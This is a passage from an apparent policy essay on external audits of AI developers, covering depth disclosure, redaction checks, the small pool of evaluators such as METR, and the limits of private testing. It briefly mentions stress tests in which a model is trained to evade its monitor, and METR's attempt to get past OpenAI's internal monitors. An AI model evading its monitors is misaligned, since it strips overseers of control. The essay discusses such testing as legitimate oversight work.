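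These reasons do not justify withholding everything. A rival that learned a model was 1.5 times as deep as a public one wouldn't know whether the extra depth came from loops or additional layers, and would learn nothing about how to train the model. The exact layout of the loops would be much more useful. A developer could therefore publish the depth, show the layout only to evaluators on its own premises, and let them read raw reasoning through a restricted connection. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would require companies to give up some intellectual property and argues that the public interest outweighs the loss, which seems right at least for the depth figure.

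The experts should also check redactions, because a developer could remove an embarrassing result and call it a trade secret. They should see the full version and be free to say publicly if the cuts make the report misleading.

### Too few evaluators

Few organisations can do this work, and the same names keep appearing. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack. Within three days in October, it published both a review of part of Anthropic's risk report and the results of its attempt to get past OpenAI's internal monitors. The White House accord requires six companies to have an external auditor by the end of December. A company that started looking only when officials announced the dates would have had four weeks to find one. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California, too, will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

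Depth reports would take this small group of evaluators the least time to check. A few interviews and a calculation take far less time than a stress test in which examiners train a model to evade its monitor. A small team could therefore check depth at every leading developer and save the longer tests for designs that had changed substantially. Shared tests would also help, because evaluators now have to learn each company's definitions before they can interpret its results.

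The shortage partly supports Representative Josh Gottheimer's claim that private testers lack the capacity to replace government reviews, but a government reviewer would have to recruit from the same small group. According to MeriTalk, when Gottheimer made the claim in Washington on 17 November, he also urged Congress to make sure CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had enough staff for its existing work.

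Private testers can't replace a government review. METR, for example, can examine only what a developer agrees to show it, and it can't delay a release if the developer refuses. A law could give private evaluators a right of access and let a public authority decide how to act on their findings. The authority would then need far fewer specialists of its own.
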